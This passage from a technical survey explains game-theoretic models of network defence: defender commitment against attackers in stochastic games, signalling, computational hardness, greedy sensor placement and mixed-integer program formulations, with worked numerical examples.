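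Unequal discount factors create such a mixture even when every payoff is a transfer between the two sides. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the defender's discount factor is 0.9 and the attacker's is 0.1. The attacker can stay outside for a payoff of 0 or step inside. Once it is inside, the defender either gives it 1 point and sends it back to the start, or traps it and collects 1 point from it at every step forever. An attacker who expects the trap stays outside, and both sides get 0.

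Suppose the defender commits to paying with probability 10/19 and trapping otherwise. The attacker discounts future losses heavily, so it values the trap at only −1/(1 − 0.1) = −1.11 when it closes. The chance of being paid exactly offsets the risk of being trapped, so the attacker is willing to step inside. The defender values the trap at 10 and earns about 6.6 overall.

This commitment is random but stationary. In a second example, the best commitment depends on how play reached the defender's decision point. The defender's discount factor is 0.9 and the attacker's is 2/3. Chance sends play to that point either directly or through a state where the attacker may collect 1 point and continue or leave with nothing. At the decision point, the defender can start a stream of payments to itself. It should always do so after a direct arrival, but only with probability 3/4 after an arrival through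 the attacker's state, because the attacker would leave if the probability were any higher. The defender earns 6.33 this way, compared with at most 5.32 if it had to use the same probability in both cases.

The result matters for security because a defender who will own the network for years has little reason to use the same discount factor as an intruder, and the zero-sum guarantee no longer holds if the two factors differ.

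### Random placement, and an attacker who finds out

Randomising can help even a defender who acts only once. In the six-node network, one fixed and visible sensor leaves the attacker a 0.80 chance of success. Suppose the defender instead tosses a coin to put the sensor on B or C, and the attacker knows about the coin but can't see how it landed. Each short route is then unwatched half the time, so an attack along it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. The long route through D and E still succeeds with probability 0.35, so the attacker's best chance falls to 0.40.

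No other way of randomising one sensor does better here. With two sensors, a fixed placement on B and C leaves the attacker a 0.35 probability of success. If the defender instead watches B and C together 53% of the time, and otherwise watches D and either B or C, chosen by a coin toss, each of the three routes succeeds with a probability of about 0.19.

These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing about the draw before choosing a route. Suppose it can scan B from the entry node, and that the scan reveals whether B has a sensor but gets the attacker caught with probability c. After a successful scan the attacker takes the unwatched short route, so scanning first is worth 0.80 × (1 − c). This is better for the attacker than not scanning whenever c is below one half. If scanning carries no risk, the attacker gets 0.80 again, and the coin toss doesn't help the defender.

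If the defender redraws the sensor's position after the scan, the result is worthless and the attacker's success probability returns to 0.40. When the defender redraws at every step, the averages in the proof above apply and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. With a single draw that stays in force, the sensor's position is a hidden part of the state, and the attacker can learn about it from each observation. The attacker then faces a partially observable MDP and must plan from its beliefs as well as its position. For example, if the scan is harmless but gives the right answer only 80% of the time, a report that B is watched raises the attacker's belief from 50% to 80%. Going through C then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, and a second scan could raise that further. The best action at the entry node depends on the scan results, so a rule based only on the attacker's position no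 longer suffices.

### Telling the attacker something on purpose

In a Markov decision process, a defender can also gain by revealing part of its random draw, though not in a game played once. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in 2011 that, in a one-shot game, a leader who may send signals about its own randomised action does no better than one who stays silent. Each signal leaves the follower facing some distribution over the leader's actions, and the leader could commit to whichever of these distributions serves it best.

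*Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) shows that this reasoning fails when the attacker must first decide whether to continue. In one of the paper's games, the attacker either stops at once, which gives the defender 0 and the attacker 1, or goes on to the following game. There is no discounting, and the paper's small number ε is set to 0.1.

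| | Attacker: Left | Attacker: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: Up | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Defender: Down | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The defender gets a nonzero payoff only if it plays Up and the attacker plays Left. Without signals, the attacker plays Left only if the defender plays Up at least 95% of the time. But the attacker then expects at most 0.1 from continuing, so it stops at the start and takes a payoff of 1. The defender therefore gets 0 from any commitment without signals.

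Now suppose the defender tosses a coin after the attacker continues, and announces the result. The defender plays Up on heads and Down on tails. The attacker replies Left to heads and Right to tails, so continuing is worth 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 to the attacker, which is more than stopping. The defender gets 1 on average. The argument for one-shot games doesn't apply because keeping only the signal that is better for the defender would make the attacker stop at the start.

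The defender's payoff can depend on when it sends the signal. In another of their games, the attacker decides twice whether to stop or go on before reaching a state where the defender acts. Stopping at the first decision gives the attacker 2 and the defender 0, while stopping at the second gives the attacker 1 and the defender 2. If the attacker goes on both times, it gets 3 or 0 depending on the defender's action, and the defender gets 0. The defender commits to playing the action that gives the attacker 3 slightly more than half the time, and reveals its draw between the two decisions. The attacker then goes on at first, since it expects slightly more than 2, and stops at the second decision if the defender has drawn the action that gives it 0. The defender's expected payoff is almost 1. If the defender reveals the draw after the second decision, the attacker expects only about 1.5 from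 going on, so it stops at the first decision. If the defender reveals the draw before the first decision, the attacker stops immediately when going on would give it 0 and goes on both times when it would get 3. The defender gets 0 in both cases.

Letchford and colleagues compare commitment with a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends moves that neither side gains by disobeying, and neither side commits. In some games they construct, the leader gets nearly 1 from commitment without signals and nearly 0 from the best correlated equilibrium, while in others it gets nearly 0 from commitment without signals and about 0.5 from correlation. Such gaps seem to be unusual, because in randomly generated games a leader with both commitment and signals did only slightly better than the best correlated equilibrium. Most of the leader's advantage came from being able to pick the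 equilibrium, especially when the players were patient, and the benefit of commitment shrank as the number of actions grew.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, study finite-horizon games in which only one player acts in each state. A complete plan for both players is drawn at the start, but each player learns a recommended action only when it is needed, and a player who disobeys receives no more recommendations. In this setting they find the leader's best commitment in time polynomial in the size of the game.

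For each state and action, their method keeps a curve showing the best trade-off between what the leader and the follower can still earn. In Conitzer's counterexample, the attacker's payoff on the curve for state 2 runs from −100 to 0, while the defender's is always 0. The defender's threat amounts to choosing one end of this curve after Left and the other after Right. Computing whole curves could take exponential time, so Zhang and colleagues evaluate only the points they need. They also note that the leader may need memory even when the follower can only stay or quit.

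### Why planning one state at a time goes wrong

An MDP can be solved backwards because the value of the future doesn't depend on what the planner does now. Commitment breaks this property even when the defender needs no memory. Dibangoye and colleagues illustrate this with the centipede game, where the two sides take turns choosing whether to stop or continue.

| If play stops at | Player who stops | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
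|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Defender | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | Attacker | 0 | 2 |
| Step 3 | Defender | 3 | 1 |
| Step 4 | Attacker | 2 | 4 |

Without commitment, the defender would stop at step 3, because stopping there gives it 3 and continuing gives it 2. The attacker would foresee this and stop at step 2, so the defender stops at step 1 and gets 1. If the defender instead commits to continuing at both of its turns, the attacker waits for its 4 and the defender gets 2. The best commitment is to continue at step 3 with probability one third, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of exactly 2 from waiting and the defender 2.67. Continuing at step 3 lowers the defender's payoff once play reaches that step, and helps only because it changes the attacker's decision at step 2.

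A possible repair to the backward method is to solve a small commitment game in every state, with the players' current estimates of future value added to their payoffs, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) compares the fixed points of this procedure with stationary equilibria, meaning commitments that are the best stationary ones from every starting state. The two coincide if the attacker is myopic, caring only about its immediate reward, or if the defender alone controls the transitions.

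An intruder who moves through a network controls the transitions, so the second condition rules out most attack planning. Memory can still help despite the coincidence. Conitzer's counterexample meets the second condition, since nobody's actions affect the transitions, yet a history-dependent commitment beats every stationary one.

Outside these cases the two solutions can differ, as one of their examples shows. In a waiting state, the attacker can linger, earning 1 per step and giving the defender nothing, or move on to a final state where the defender earns 2 per step and the attacker nothing. The defender can also harass the attacker in the waiting state, which lowers both rewards and ends the wait. With discount factors of 1/4 for the defender and 1/2 for the attacker, the best stationary commitment is to harass one third of the time. Lingering is then worth 0 on average, so the attacker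 loses nothing by moving on, and the defender's value is 2/3. The repeated procedure instead finds a value of 0, because it treats the attacker's future gain from lingering as fixed and does not account for harassment reducing that gain as well.

In the same example, if the defender's discount factor is above 1/3, the procedure has no fixed point and cycles forever. If it is below 1/5, no stationary commitment is best from both states. A defender starting in the waiting state would lure the attacker onward by promising generous treatment in the final state, but a defender starting in the final state would never make that promise. Vorobeychik and Singh wrongly assumed in their first proof that one stationary commitment is best from every state. Bucarey and colleagues prove that a best stationary commitment exists for any single starting state, which is enough for a defender who knows where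 attacks begin.

Dibangoye and colleagues make a step-by-step method valid again by redefining the state as a credible set. Once the defender has fixed its rules for the first t steps, each way the attacker could have behaved gives a probability distribution over histories and a total earned so far by each side. The credible set contains all of these possibilities. Each credible set, together with the defender's rule for the next step, determines the one that follows. The defender receives its reward only when its plan is complete. The attacker's best reply is then the possibility with the highest total for the attacker, with ties broken in the defender's favour.

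The defender's problem is now an MDP whose states are credible sets, and they prove that its optimal value is the same as in the original game. If the defender commits to continuing twice in the centipede game, the final set includes stopping at step 2, worth 2 to the attacker, and stopping at step 4, worth 4. The attacker chooses to stop at step 4, so the defender gets 2. The theory needs a finite horizon, but cutting off a discounted game late enough changes its value very little. With rewards of at most 100 per step and γ = 0.9, cutting the game off after 66 steps changes a player's discounted total by at most 1.

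The sets grow quickly, and even finding the best deterministic memoryless commitment is NP-hard. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore use a sample of the sets, and they tested this approximation on five small games with a limit of ten minutes per run. One game was based on Conitzer's counterexample, with a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. With memory, the defender lost 0 over both three and fifteen steps, while the best memoryless policy lost 1,000 over three steps and 5,000 over fifteen. In the centipede game, memory helped slightly, and only over longer horizons, with 7 against 6.67 at eight steps. In a zero-sum patrolling game, memory gained nothing, as expected from the theory, and over six steps the version with memory took 66 seconds while the memoryless one took 4.

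## Proofs about difficulty, and the structure that removes it

An attacker who knows the defence can find the best plan by solving a linear program, so the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. In November 2026 OpenAI strengthened this guarantee by publishing a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on the size of the numbers in the program. The optimisation researcher Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the field's two big open problems. For an attacker's MDP, the number of operations therefore stays bounded however close the discount factor is to 1.

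The defender has no comparable guarantee. For many versions of the defender's problem, researchers have proved that a polynomial-time method would also give polynomial-time methods for a long list of well-known problems that have no known ones. These proofs rely on particular assumptions, which some defenders can avoid.

### What the hardness proofs assume

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. Suppose the defender can list every state of the attacker's MDP and chooses among yes-or-no measures. Deciding whether some defence within the budget keeps the attacker's optimal value below 0.4 is then in NP, because a computer can check any proposed defence by solving the attacker's MDP. Finding such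 a defence is the difficult part, since there are about ten billion ways to put ten sensors in fifty places.

Bi-level problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear and have no yes-or-no variables. Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, trace this result to Jeroslow (1985) and to Ben-Ayed and Blair (1990). Hansen, Jaumard and Savard (1992) showed that the problem stays hard when all its numbers are small. These results do not settle how hard it is to defend against an MDP attacker, which is a special case with a lot of structure and needs separate proofs.

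The most severe results concern attackers whose state is described by facts, such as "has the access card", that actions make true or false. Thirty such facts give more than a billion states, so listing every state soon becomes impractical. Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that choosing mitigations in this setting is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. The result holds under both strong and weak tie-breaking, even if each mitigation removes only one action.

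The two levels are not the cause of this difficulty. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, study a deterministic model in which the leader carries out a plan and the follower then looks for the cheapest plan that reaches its goal. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is planning for one agent. To show that it is no harder, they guess the leader's plan and then check that the follower's goal has become unreachable. Neither guessing the plan nor checking for unreachability instead of reachability takes the problem outside PSPACE. To show that it is no easier, they give the leader no actions, which leaves only the follower's planning problem.

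The extra level does affect the problem's difficulty when the plans or the actions are restricted. A precondition is a fact that must be true or false before an action can start, and an effect is a fact that the action changes.

| Restriction | One planner: can it reach the goal? | Leader first: can it stop the follower? |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Plans of polynomial length, with limits on cost | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
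| One precondition per action, and one effect, which makes a fact true | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Preconditions only require facts to be true, and each action has one effect | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The class Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, something holds?" Here the question is whether some defence makes every short attack plan fail. Even checking a single defence is difficult, because it means ruling out every such plan.

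An integer program of polynomial size can only express problems in NP. These results therefore imply that, unless NP = Σ₂ᴾ, no such program can express the defender's problem when attack plans are short and there are too many facts to expand into states. Compact integer programs do exist if the defender can list the states.

The problem can also be hard when the attacker makes only one decision. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic memoryless commitment is NP-hard, using a follower who only chooses whether to accept or refuse. They start from the problem of finding a tour that visits every place on a map exactly once. Suppose a walker earns 1 point on each visit to the starting place. A walker who follows a deterministic memoryless rule and returns every n steps earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γⁿ). With five places and γ = 0.9, a full tour earns about 2.44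 and a loop through four places earns about 2.91. A walker whose total is exactly 1/(1 − γ⁵) must therefore have found a full tour.

The leader in the game is the walker. The follower gets 2.44 minus the leader's total if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, so it accepts only if the total is at most 2.44. The leader gets only 1.44 if the follower refuses, so it can earn 2.44 only by completing a full tour.

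This argument does not cover leaders who randomise, who could mix a short loop with a dead end to reach an average of 2.44 without any tour. In this game, a linear program would find the best randomised rule, because the follower's condition is just a cap on an expected total.

### Set cover as a sensor problem

*Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan, 2009) shows how to encode set cover, a well-known hard problem, as a sensor placement problem. In set cover, one must choose a limited number of groups from a list so that everyone belongs to at least one chosen group. The encoding has one network node for each group and one intruder for each person. Each intruder's route passes through the nodes of all the groups the corresponding person belongs to.

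Their illustration has six people and five groups, numbered here for convenience.

| Node | Intruders who pass through it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 6 |

Sensors on nodes 2 and 4 catch all six intruders, and groups 2 and 4 together contain all six people. In general, k sensors can catch every intruder exactly when k groups can cover every person. A fast method for placing sensors would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard.

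Each intruder has only one route, so the difficulty comes entirely from the overlaps between routes. A defender facing several types of attacker has this problem even if the attackers see the sensors, because seeing them doesn't help an intruder who has no other route.

The construction uses many intruders. Gutfraind and colleagues left open whether the problem is NP-hard for a single intruder who moves at random and does not react, and they conjectured that it is. For a single intruder who does react, they cite earlier proofs that it is NP-hard to choose a fixed number of links to remove so that the shortest remaining route is as long as possible, and that even good approximations are hard to find. That problem is a zero-sum game in which no step fails, so zero-sum games can be hard to solve even without failed steps.

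### When the attacker's gain is the defender's loss

Zero-sum payoffs do remove one of the two levels. The defender wants to make the attacker's best value as small as possible, and the linear program for that value is already a minimisation. The defender can therefore minimise over the defence x and the candidate values v together:

minimise Σₛ μ(s) v(s) over x in X and v

subject to v(s) ≥ Rₓ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pₓ(s′|s,a) v(s′)  for every state s and action a.

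For each x, minimising pushes v down to the attacker's best value, as in the attacker's own linear program, so the program does not need to include the attacker's policy. The program also gives a usable guarantee if the solver stops early, because for any pair (x, v) that meets the constraints, the attacker can't earn more than Σₛ μ(s) v(s) against x.

With general-sum payoffs, the defender needs to know which action the attacker takes, and the inequalities don't determine this. The defender must add a condition that the attacker uses an action only if its inequality holds with equality. This either-or condition applies to each state and action and is not linear.

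Even in the zero-sum case, the program is often difficult to solve without more structure. With sensors, it still contains products of the two unknowns, such as x(B) v(B) in the six-node network. If the sensors are also yes-or-no choices under a common budget, the hardness proofs above still apply.

### Defences that change only the attacker's costs

The products disappear if the defence leaves the transition probabilities alone and changes rewards linearly. For example, extra authentication steps might make a move more laborious without making it less likely to succeed. If x(s,a) is the cost that the defender adds to action a in state s, the constraint becomes

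v(s) ≥ R(s,a) − x(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

which is linear in x and v together. If the budget constraint is also linear, the entire zero-sum problem is one linear program, and it is no harder in principle than the attacker's own planning.

Suppose the defender of the six-node network can add a total cost of 0.6, which the attacker incurs on setting out. Before any added cost, the short routes through B and C are each worth 0.80 to the attacker, and the long route through D is worth 0.35. If the defender puts all 0.6 on B, the attacker takes C and still gets 0.80. Putting 0.3 on each short route lowers both to 0.50, which is then the attacker's best value.

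No other split does better for the defender. An attacker who tosses a fair coin between B and C loses, on average, half of the total the defender has put on those two routes. This loss is at most 0.3, so the attacker can always secure an average of at least 0.50. The coin toss is the attacker's occupancy measure that solves the dual linear program.

Each additional 0.1 of budget lowers the attacker's value by 0.05 until the budget reaches 0.9, when all three routes are worth 0.35. After that, the defender has to raise the cost of all three routes at once, so each additional 0.1 lowers the value by only about 0.033. Even a small budget helps, unlike a single sensor, because the defender can divide the cost between the routes.

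This program minimises the attacker's net profit. At a profit of 0.50, the attacker still sets out for B or C and still reaches the target with probability 0.80. This is good for the defender only if the attacker's costs count as the defender's gain, or if the attacker has something better to do. An attacker who could earn 0.55 elsewhere would leave, and a budget slightly above 0.5 would be enough to make that happen. The program can therefore be used to find the smallest budget that deters an attacker whose alternatives the defender knows.

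If the defender instead cares about which route or target the attacker chooses, one linear program is not enough. For any single policy π, a linear program can find the smallest added costs that make π a best response, because both the value of π and the conditions that no other action does better are linear in those costs. But each deterministic policy needs its own program, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The decoy problem has this form, which is why the defender's payoff jumped as the decoy's apparent value rose.

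### A separate decision in every state

Some defences change the transitions but consist of independent decisions. A defender who chooses the probabilities of its own actions separately in each state, with no limit that links one state to another, can solve the zero-sum game by a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Starting from any estimate V₀, the defender repeats

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over x(·|s) of maxₐ Σ_d x(d|s) [ R(s,d,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,d,a) Vₖ(s′) ].

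In each state, this is a small one-shot game that a linear program can solve, with payoffs equal to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the estimates converge to the value of the game, and the last round's mixed strategies form a nearly optimal stationary commitment. Cutting the error by a factor of one million takes 62 rounds for γ = 0.8 but about 13,800 for γ = 0.999.

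The number of rounds can become exponential in the length of the problem's description, because a few digits are enough to write a discount factor extremely close to 1. Several results from late 2026 address this case. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, find the fixed point of such an iteration differently. Their algorithm keeps a box that must contain the answer, with one dimension for each state, and repeatedly shrinks every side to seven eighths of its length. The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that its exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of states. The algorithm approximates the values of Shapley's games and exactly solves games in which only one player acts in each state.

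For such turn-based games, Lu, Xiao and Fang's *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) proves a polynomial bound for any fixed number k of chance states, where the next state is random and neither player chooses it. The bound holds for every discount factor and for long-run average rewards, and the case k = 0 covers all games without chance. A few weeks earlier, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) called it a major open question whether a polynomial algorithm exists for games without chance, and gave an algorithm that is fast on slightly perturbed inputs.

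The result of Lu and colleagues is less useful for attack graphs, where almost every exploit can fail. Their bound is N^O(2ᵏ), where N measures the size of the game and k is the number of chance states, so the exponent roughly doubles with each additional chance state. When these papers appeared, no known polynomial algorithm could solve turn-based games with arbitrarily many chance states. In practice, this matters mainly for very patient players, because Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had already shown in 2013 that an older method, which improves one player's strategy step by step, solves turn-based games in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

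Shapley's model assumes that each side's options do not depend on the other side's move, but blocking an exploit changes which actions the attacker has. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald showed in 2022 that a similar iteration works for zero-sum games where the leader moves first in every state and its move limits what the follower can do there. The order of moves can matter in these games even though the payoffs are directly opposed. Their method replaces Shapley's one-shot game in each state with the problem of finding the leader's best first move, and it takes polynomial time under convexity assumptions.

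All of this depends on the defender's decisions in different states being separate, and a shared budget links them. Suppose the defender of the six-node network has two sensors and can reposition them in each state, knowing where the attacker is. When the attacker is on D, the defender watches E, so D is worth nothing to the attacker. The defender can therefore watch B and C when the attacker is at the entry node, and the attacker's value there is 0. But if the sensors must stay where the defender first puts them, watching B and C leaves the long route open, and the attacker gets 0.35. If the defender places them at random and hides the placement, the attacker still gets about 0.19. The iteration gives 0 because it uses the same two sensors at the entry node and again at D.

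Adding the number of unused sensors to the state would stop the defender from using a sensor twice, but it would still assume that the defender can wait to see which way the attacker goes before placing the next one. When sensors are placed before the attack, a sensor on a route that the attacker avoids can't be used elsewhere, and the best use of a sensor in one state depends on how the defender has protected every other route. Solving the states one at a time can't account for this.

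### Diminishing returns, and attackers who do not react

A shared budget causes less trouble if each additional sensor helps less than it would have earlier. A function of a set is submodular if adding an item to a set never increases the function by more than adding it to a subset of that set.

Gutfraind and colleagues prove this property for evaders who move at random along a network and do not change their behaviour when the defender installs sensors. They have in mind, for example, bank robbers who flee without knowing where the police have set up roadblocks. Let Q(p) be the probability that the evader takes route p. If the sensor on a link catches an evader who crosses it with probability d, the probability that the evader takes route p and the sensors catch it is

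Q(p) × [ 1 − the product of (1 − d) over the watched links on p ].

A new sensor on the route adds the chance that the evader gets past all the existing sensors and is stopped by the new one. The more sensors the route already has, the smaller this addition is. The sum over all routes also has diminishing returns.

The defender can then use a greedy method, which adds the sensor with the largest immediate gain until it has placed the B sensors the budget allows. At every step, adding all the sensors in the best set would close the remaining gap to the optimum, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it on its own. After B steps, at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible probability of capture.

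Diminishing returns also save computation. A sensor's gain never rises as the defender adds others, so an old estimate of its gain is still an upper bound. If a sensor's updated gain exceeds the old estimates for all the others, the method can choose it without updating those. Gutfraind and colleagues tested this with a budget of ten sensors on 50 artificial networks, each with 100 nodes, about 1,600 links and two evaders. The method found the same solutions as the plain greedy method, using about 30 evaluations of the objective on average instead of nearly 32,000.

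They also compared the greedy method with an exact integer-programming solver on networks of this size with four evaders. The greedy method took 1 to 20 seconds, while the exact solver took from less than a second to 9.75 hours and in most runs found no better solution. On the problem that took the solver 9.75 hours, the greedy method reached 75% of the optimum in less than ten seconds.

The guarantee fails for an attacker who reacts, because the probability that the attacker takes a route then depends on sensors elsewhere. In the six-node network, placing a visible sensor on B first gains nothing, since the attacker switches to C. Adding a second sensor on C lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.35. The sensor on C would also have gained nothing if placed first, so returns increase instead of diminishing.

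A greedy defender isn't guaranteed any fixed percentage of the best possible gain against reactive attackers. Suppose the defender can also buy a poor detector at the entry node that stops 1% of all attackers. It lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.792, while any other single sensor has no effect, so the greedy method buys it first. The one remaining sensor can't close both short routes, so the second purchase gains nothing. The total gain is 0.008, less than 2% of the 0.45 available from watching B and C. A detector that stopped even fewer attackers would make this fraction smaller.

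Whether the greedy bound applies therefore depends on what the attacker can see. Hidden sensors don't change the attacker's plan, so the bound applies at least until the attacker learns about them from failed attempts.

The attacker can also face diminishing returns. Tanınmış and Sinnl study games in which the defender removes some items and the attacker then picks the best set of remaining items within its budget, where the value of a set is submodular. For example, the attacker might choose a few sites to serve as many customers as possible, where the sites' service areas overlap. Removing an item then lowers the attacker's value by at most what the item would be worth on its own. The defender can therefore use a single attack set to calculate a lower bound on the attacker's value under every possible defence.

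Tanınmış and Sinnl used improved versions of these bounds in an exact method that solved 104 of 108 such test problems to optimality. In the other four, the gap between the best solution found and the best proven bound was at most 3%. A general-purpose bi-level solver still had gaps of at least 54% after an hour.

A multi-step attack usually lacks this property, because the steps of a route depend on one another. In the six-node network, access to D is worth nothing to the attacker without access to E, but the two together are worth 0.35. The method works better for problems where the attacker chooses among overlapping targets than for those where the attacker must complete a chain of exploits.

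### Networks without loops, and short attacks

Many models assume that the attack graph has no loops, so no chain of exploits leads back to where it began. Kouam and Rass justify this by noting that an attacker has no reason to return to an earlier point after an exploit succeeds. They still allow the attacker to fall back to an earlier stage, for example after a dead end or because of the defender's actions.

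Without loops, one can order the states so that every step leads forward, then calculate their values in a single pass from the end, with no need for repeated estimates or discounting. Shapley's method also becomes a single pass, with one small game to solve in each state, as long as the defender's decisions in different states are separate. A failed exploit that leaves the attacker in place is a harmless loop, because one can solve for that state's value directly.

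With a shared budget, however, the problem is NP-hard even when the network has no loops. In their set cover construction, Gutfraind and colleagues number the nodes and let intruders move only towards higher numbers, which rules out loops. The problem stays NP-hard even when each intruder passes through only two nodes. This happens when every person belongs to exactly two groups, which turns set cover into the vertex cover problem, also NP-hard.

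A short horizon reduces the number of attacker replies the defender has to consider. If no step can fail, an attacker with four actions in each state and at most five steps has no more than 4⁵, or 1,024, plans. The defender can list them all, but it still has to search its own possible placements. If steps can fail, a plan must also include what to do after each failure, and the number of plans grows much faster.

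Making a copy of each state for every time step also turns any attack with a deadline into a problem without loops. But if the defender can't move a sensor on the file server between steps, it affects every copy of the file server's state, so the defender again has a choice that links many states.

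## Turning two levels into one program: derivations and solver tests

When a shared budget links the states, the defender can't solve them one at a time. It can often write both levels as a single mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give that to a general-purpose solver. The hardness proofs suggest that the solver will need exponential time on some problems, but the solver gives a bound on how far its best solution is from the optimum. The main obstacle to writing the MILP is the products of the defender's unknowns and the attacker's, which aren't linear. An exact MILP is possible if every product contains a yes-or-no variable.

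### Sensors in the zero-sum case

Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target and there is no discounting, so v(s) is the attacker's chance of success from state s. The zero-sum program from the previous section minimises Σₛ μ(s) v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ (1 − x(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)  for every state s and action a,

with v = 1 at a target, v = 0 once the attacker is caught, and a limit on the number of sensors. Kouam and Rass replace each product (1 − x(s)) v(s′) with a new variable W(s,s′). The constraint becomes linear:

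v(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) W(s,s′).

Four more inequalities, with a constant M, make W equal to the product:

W(s,s′) ≤ M (1 − x(s))

W(s,s′) ≥ −M (1 − x(s))

W(s,s′) ≤ v(s′) + M x(s)

W(s,s′) ≥ v(s′) − M x(s)

If s has no sensor, x(s) = 0 and the last two inequalities give W = v(s′), while the first two only keep W between −M and M. If s has a sensor, the first two give W = 0, and the last two only keep v(s′) between −M and M. These are big-M constraints, which the yes-or-no variable x(s) switches on or off. M must be large enough that an inequality excludes nothing when it is off. M = 1 is enough here because v and W are probabilities.

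The zero-sum problem needs only two lower bounds, W ≥ 0 and W ≥ v(s′) − x(s). A larger W can only raise the attacker's value, which the program minimises, so the solver has no reason to set W above these bounds. (In their program for attackers with mistaken beliefs, Kouam and Rass print the second bound as W ≥ v(s′), without the term −x(s). Taken literally, that would rule out any sensor one step before a target, because W would have to be both 0 and at least 1.)

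For the six-node network with two sensors, substituting the bounds for W leaves a program small enough to solve by hand:

minimise v(A)

subject to v(A) ≥ 0.80 v(B), v(A) ≥ 0.80 v(C), v(A) ≥ 0.35 v(D),

v(B) ≥ 1 − x(B), v(C) ≥ 1 − x(C), v(D) ≥ v(E) − x(D), v(E) ≥ 1 − x(E),

x(B) + x(C) + x(D) + x(E) ≤ 2,

where every v is at least 0 and every x is 0 or 1. Sensors on B and C make v(B) and v(C) zero. The long route stays open, so v(E) = v(D) = 1 and v(A) = 0.35. Any other pair leaves B or C unwatched, which gives at least 0.80. The answer is therefore 0.35, the same as in the earlier list of placements.

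A solver finds this answer by first letting each x take any value between 0 and 1. The optimum of this linear program, called the relaxation, is a lower bound on what any real placement can achieve. Here the bound is about 0.187, with x(B) and x(C) at 0.77 and a total of 0.47 on the long route. This matches the earlier 0.19 for two hidden, randomly placed sensors, because each fraction can serve as the probability of watching a node. The solver then splits the problem into x(B) = 0 and x(B) = 1. The first branch can't do better than 0.80. In the second, the solver splits on x(C) in the same way and reaches 0.35. It can then discard the branches with a bound of 0.80.

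Some problems are small enough to solve without combining the two levels into one program. The largest network that Kouam and Rass study has 33 nodes, five of them targets, so there are 98,280 ways to put five sensors on the other nodes. Each placement takes one backward pass to evaluate, so a computer can try them all. Kouam and Rass give no solution times for their MILP.

### When the two sides have different payoffs

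If the defender has its own payoffs, the program must work out which action the attacker takes. Vorobeychik and Singh introduce a yes-or-no variable z(s,a) for each state and action, with exactly one z equal to 1 in each state. Let Q_A(s,a) be what the attacker gets by taking action a in state s and then following its plan, and Q_D(s,a) what the defender gets in the same case. The program maximises Σₛ μ(s) v_D(s) subject to

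0 ≤ v_A(s) − Q_A(s,a) ≤ M (1 − z(s,a))

v_D(s) − Q_D(s,a) ≤ M (1 − z(s,a)).

The left-hand inequality makes v_A(s) at least as large as the worth of every action. For the action with z = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so v_A(s) must equal that action's worth, and the action is a best response for the attacker. The second line then caps the defender's value at what that action gives the defender. It needs no lower bound because the program maximises v_D. If two actions tie for the attacker, the solver can set z = 1 for either and picks the one that is better for the defender, so the program assumes strong tie-breaking.

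The earlier decoy example fits this form without any products. Setting z = 1 for the decoy requires v_A = 0.90y, and v_A must be at least the 0.80 available through B or C. The program therefore gives the same threshold as before, y = 8/9.

With sensors, Q_A and Q_D contain products of x with v_A and v_D, and the four inequalities above remove these products. The program now needs all four for the attacker's products, because nothing pushes v_A in one fixed direction. It also has many more binary variables, since an attacker with 1,000 states and ten actions in each adds 10,000 of them, however few sensors the defender has.

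Li and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty when some sensors are visible and others stealthy. They reduce the problem to two MILPs solved in turn. The second places the stealthy sensors, treating the attacker's best response as fixed.

### The same reduction through duality

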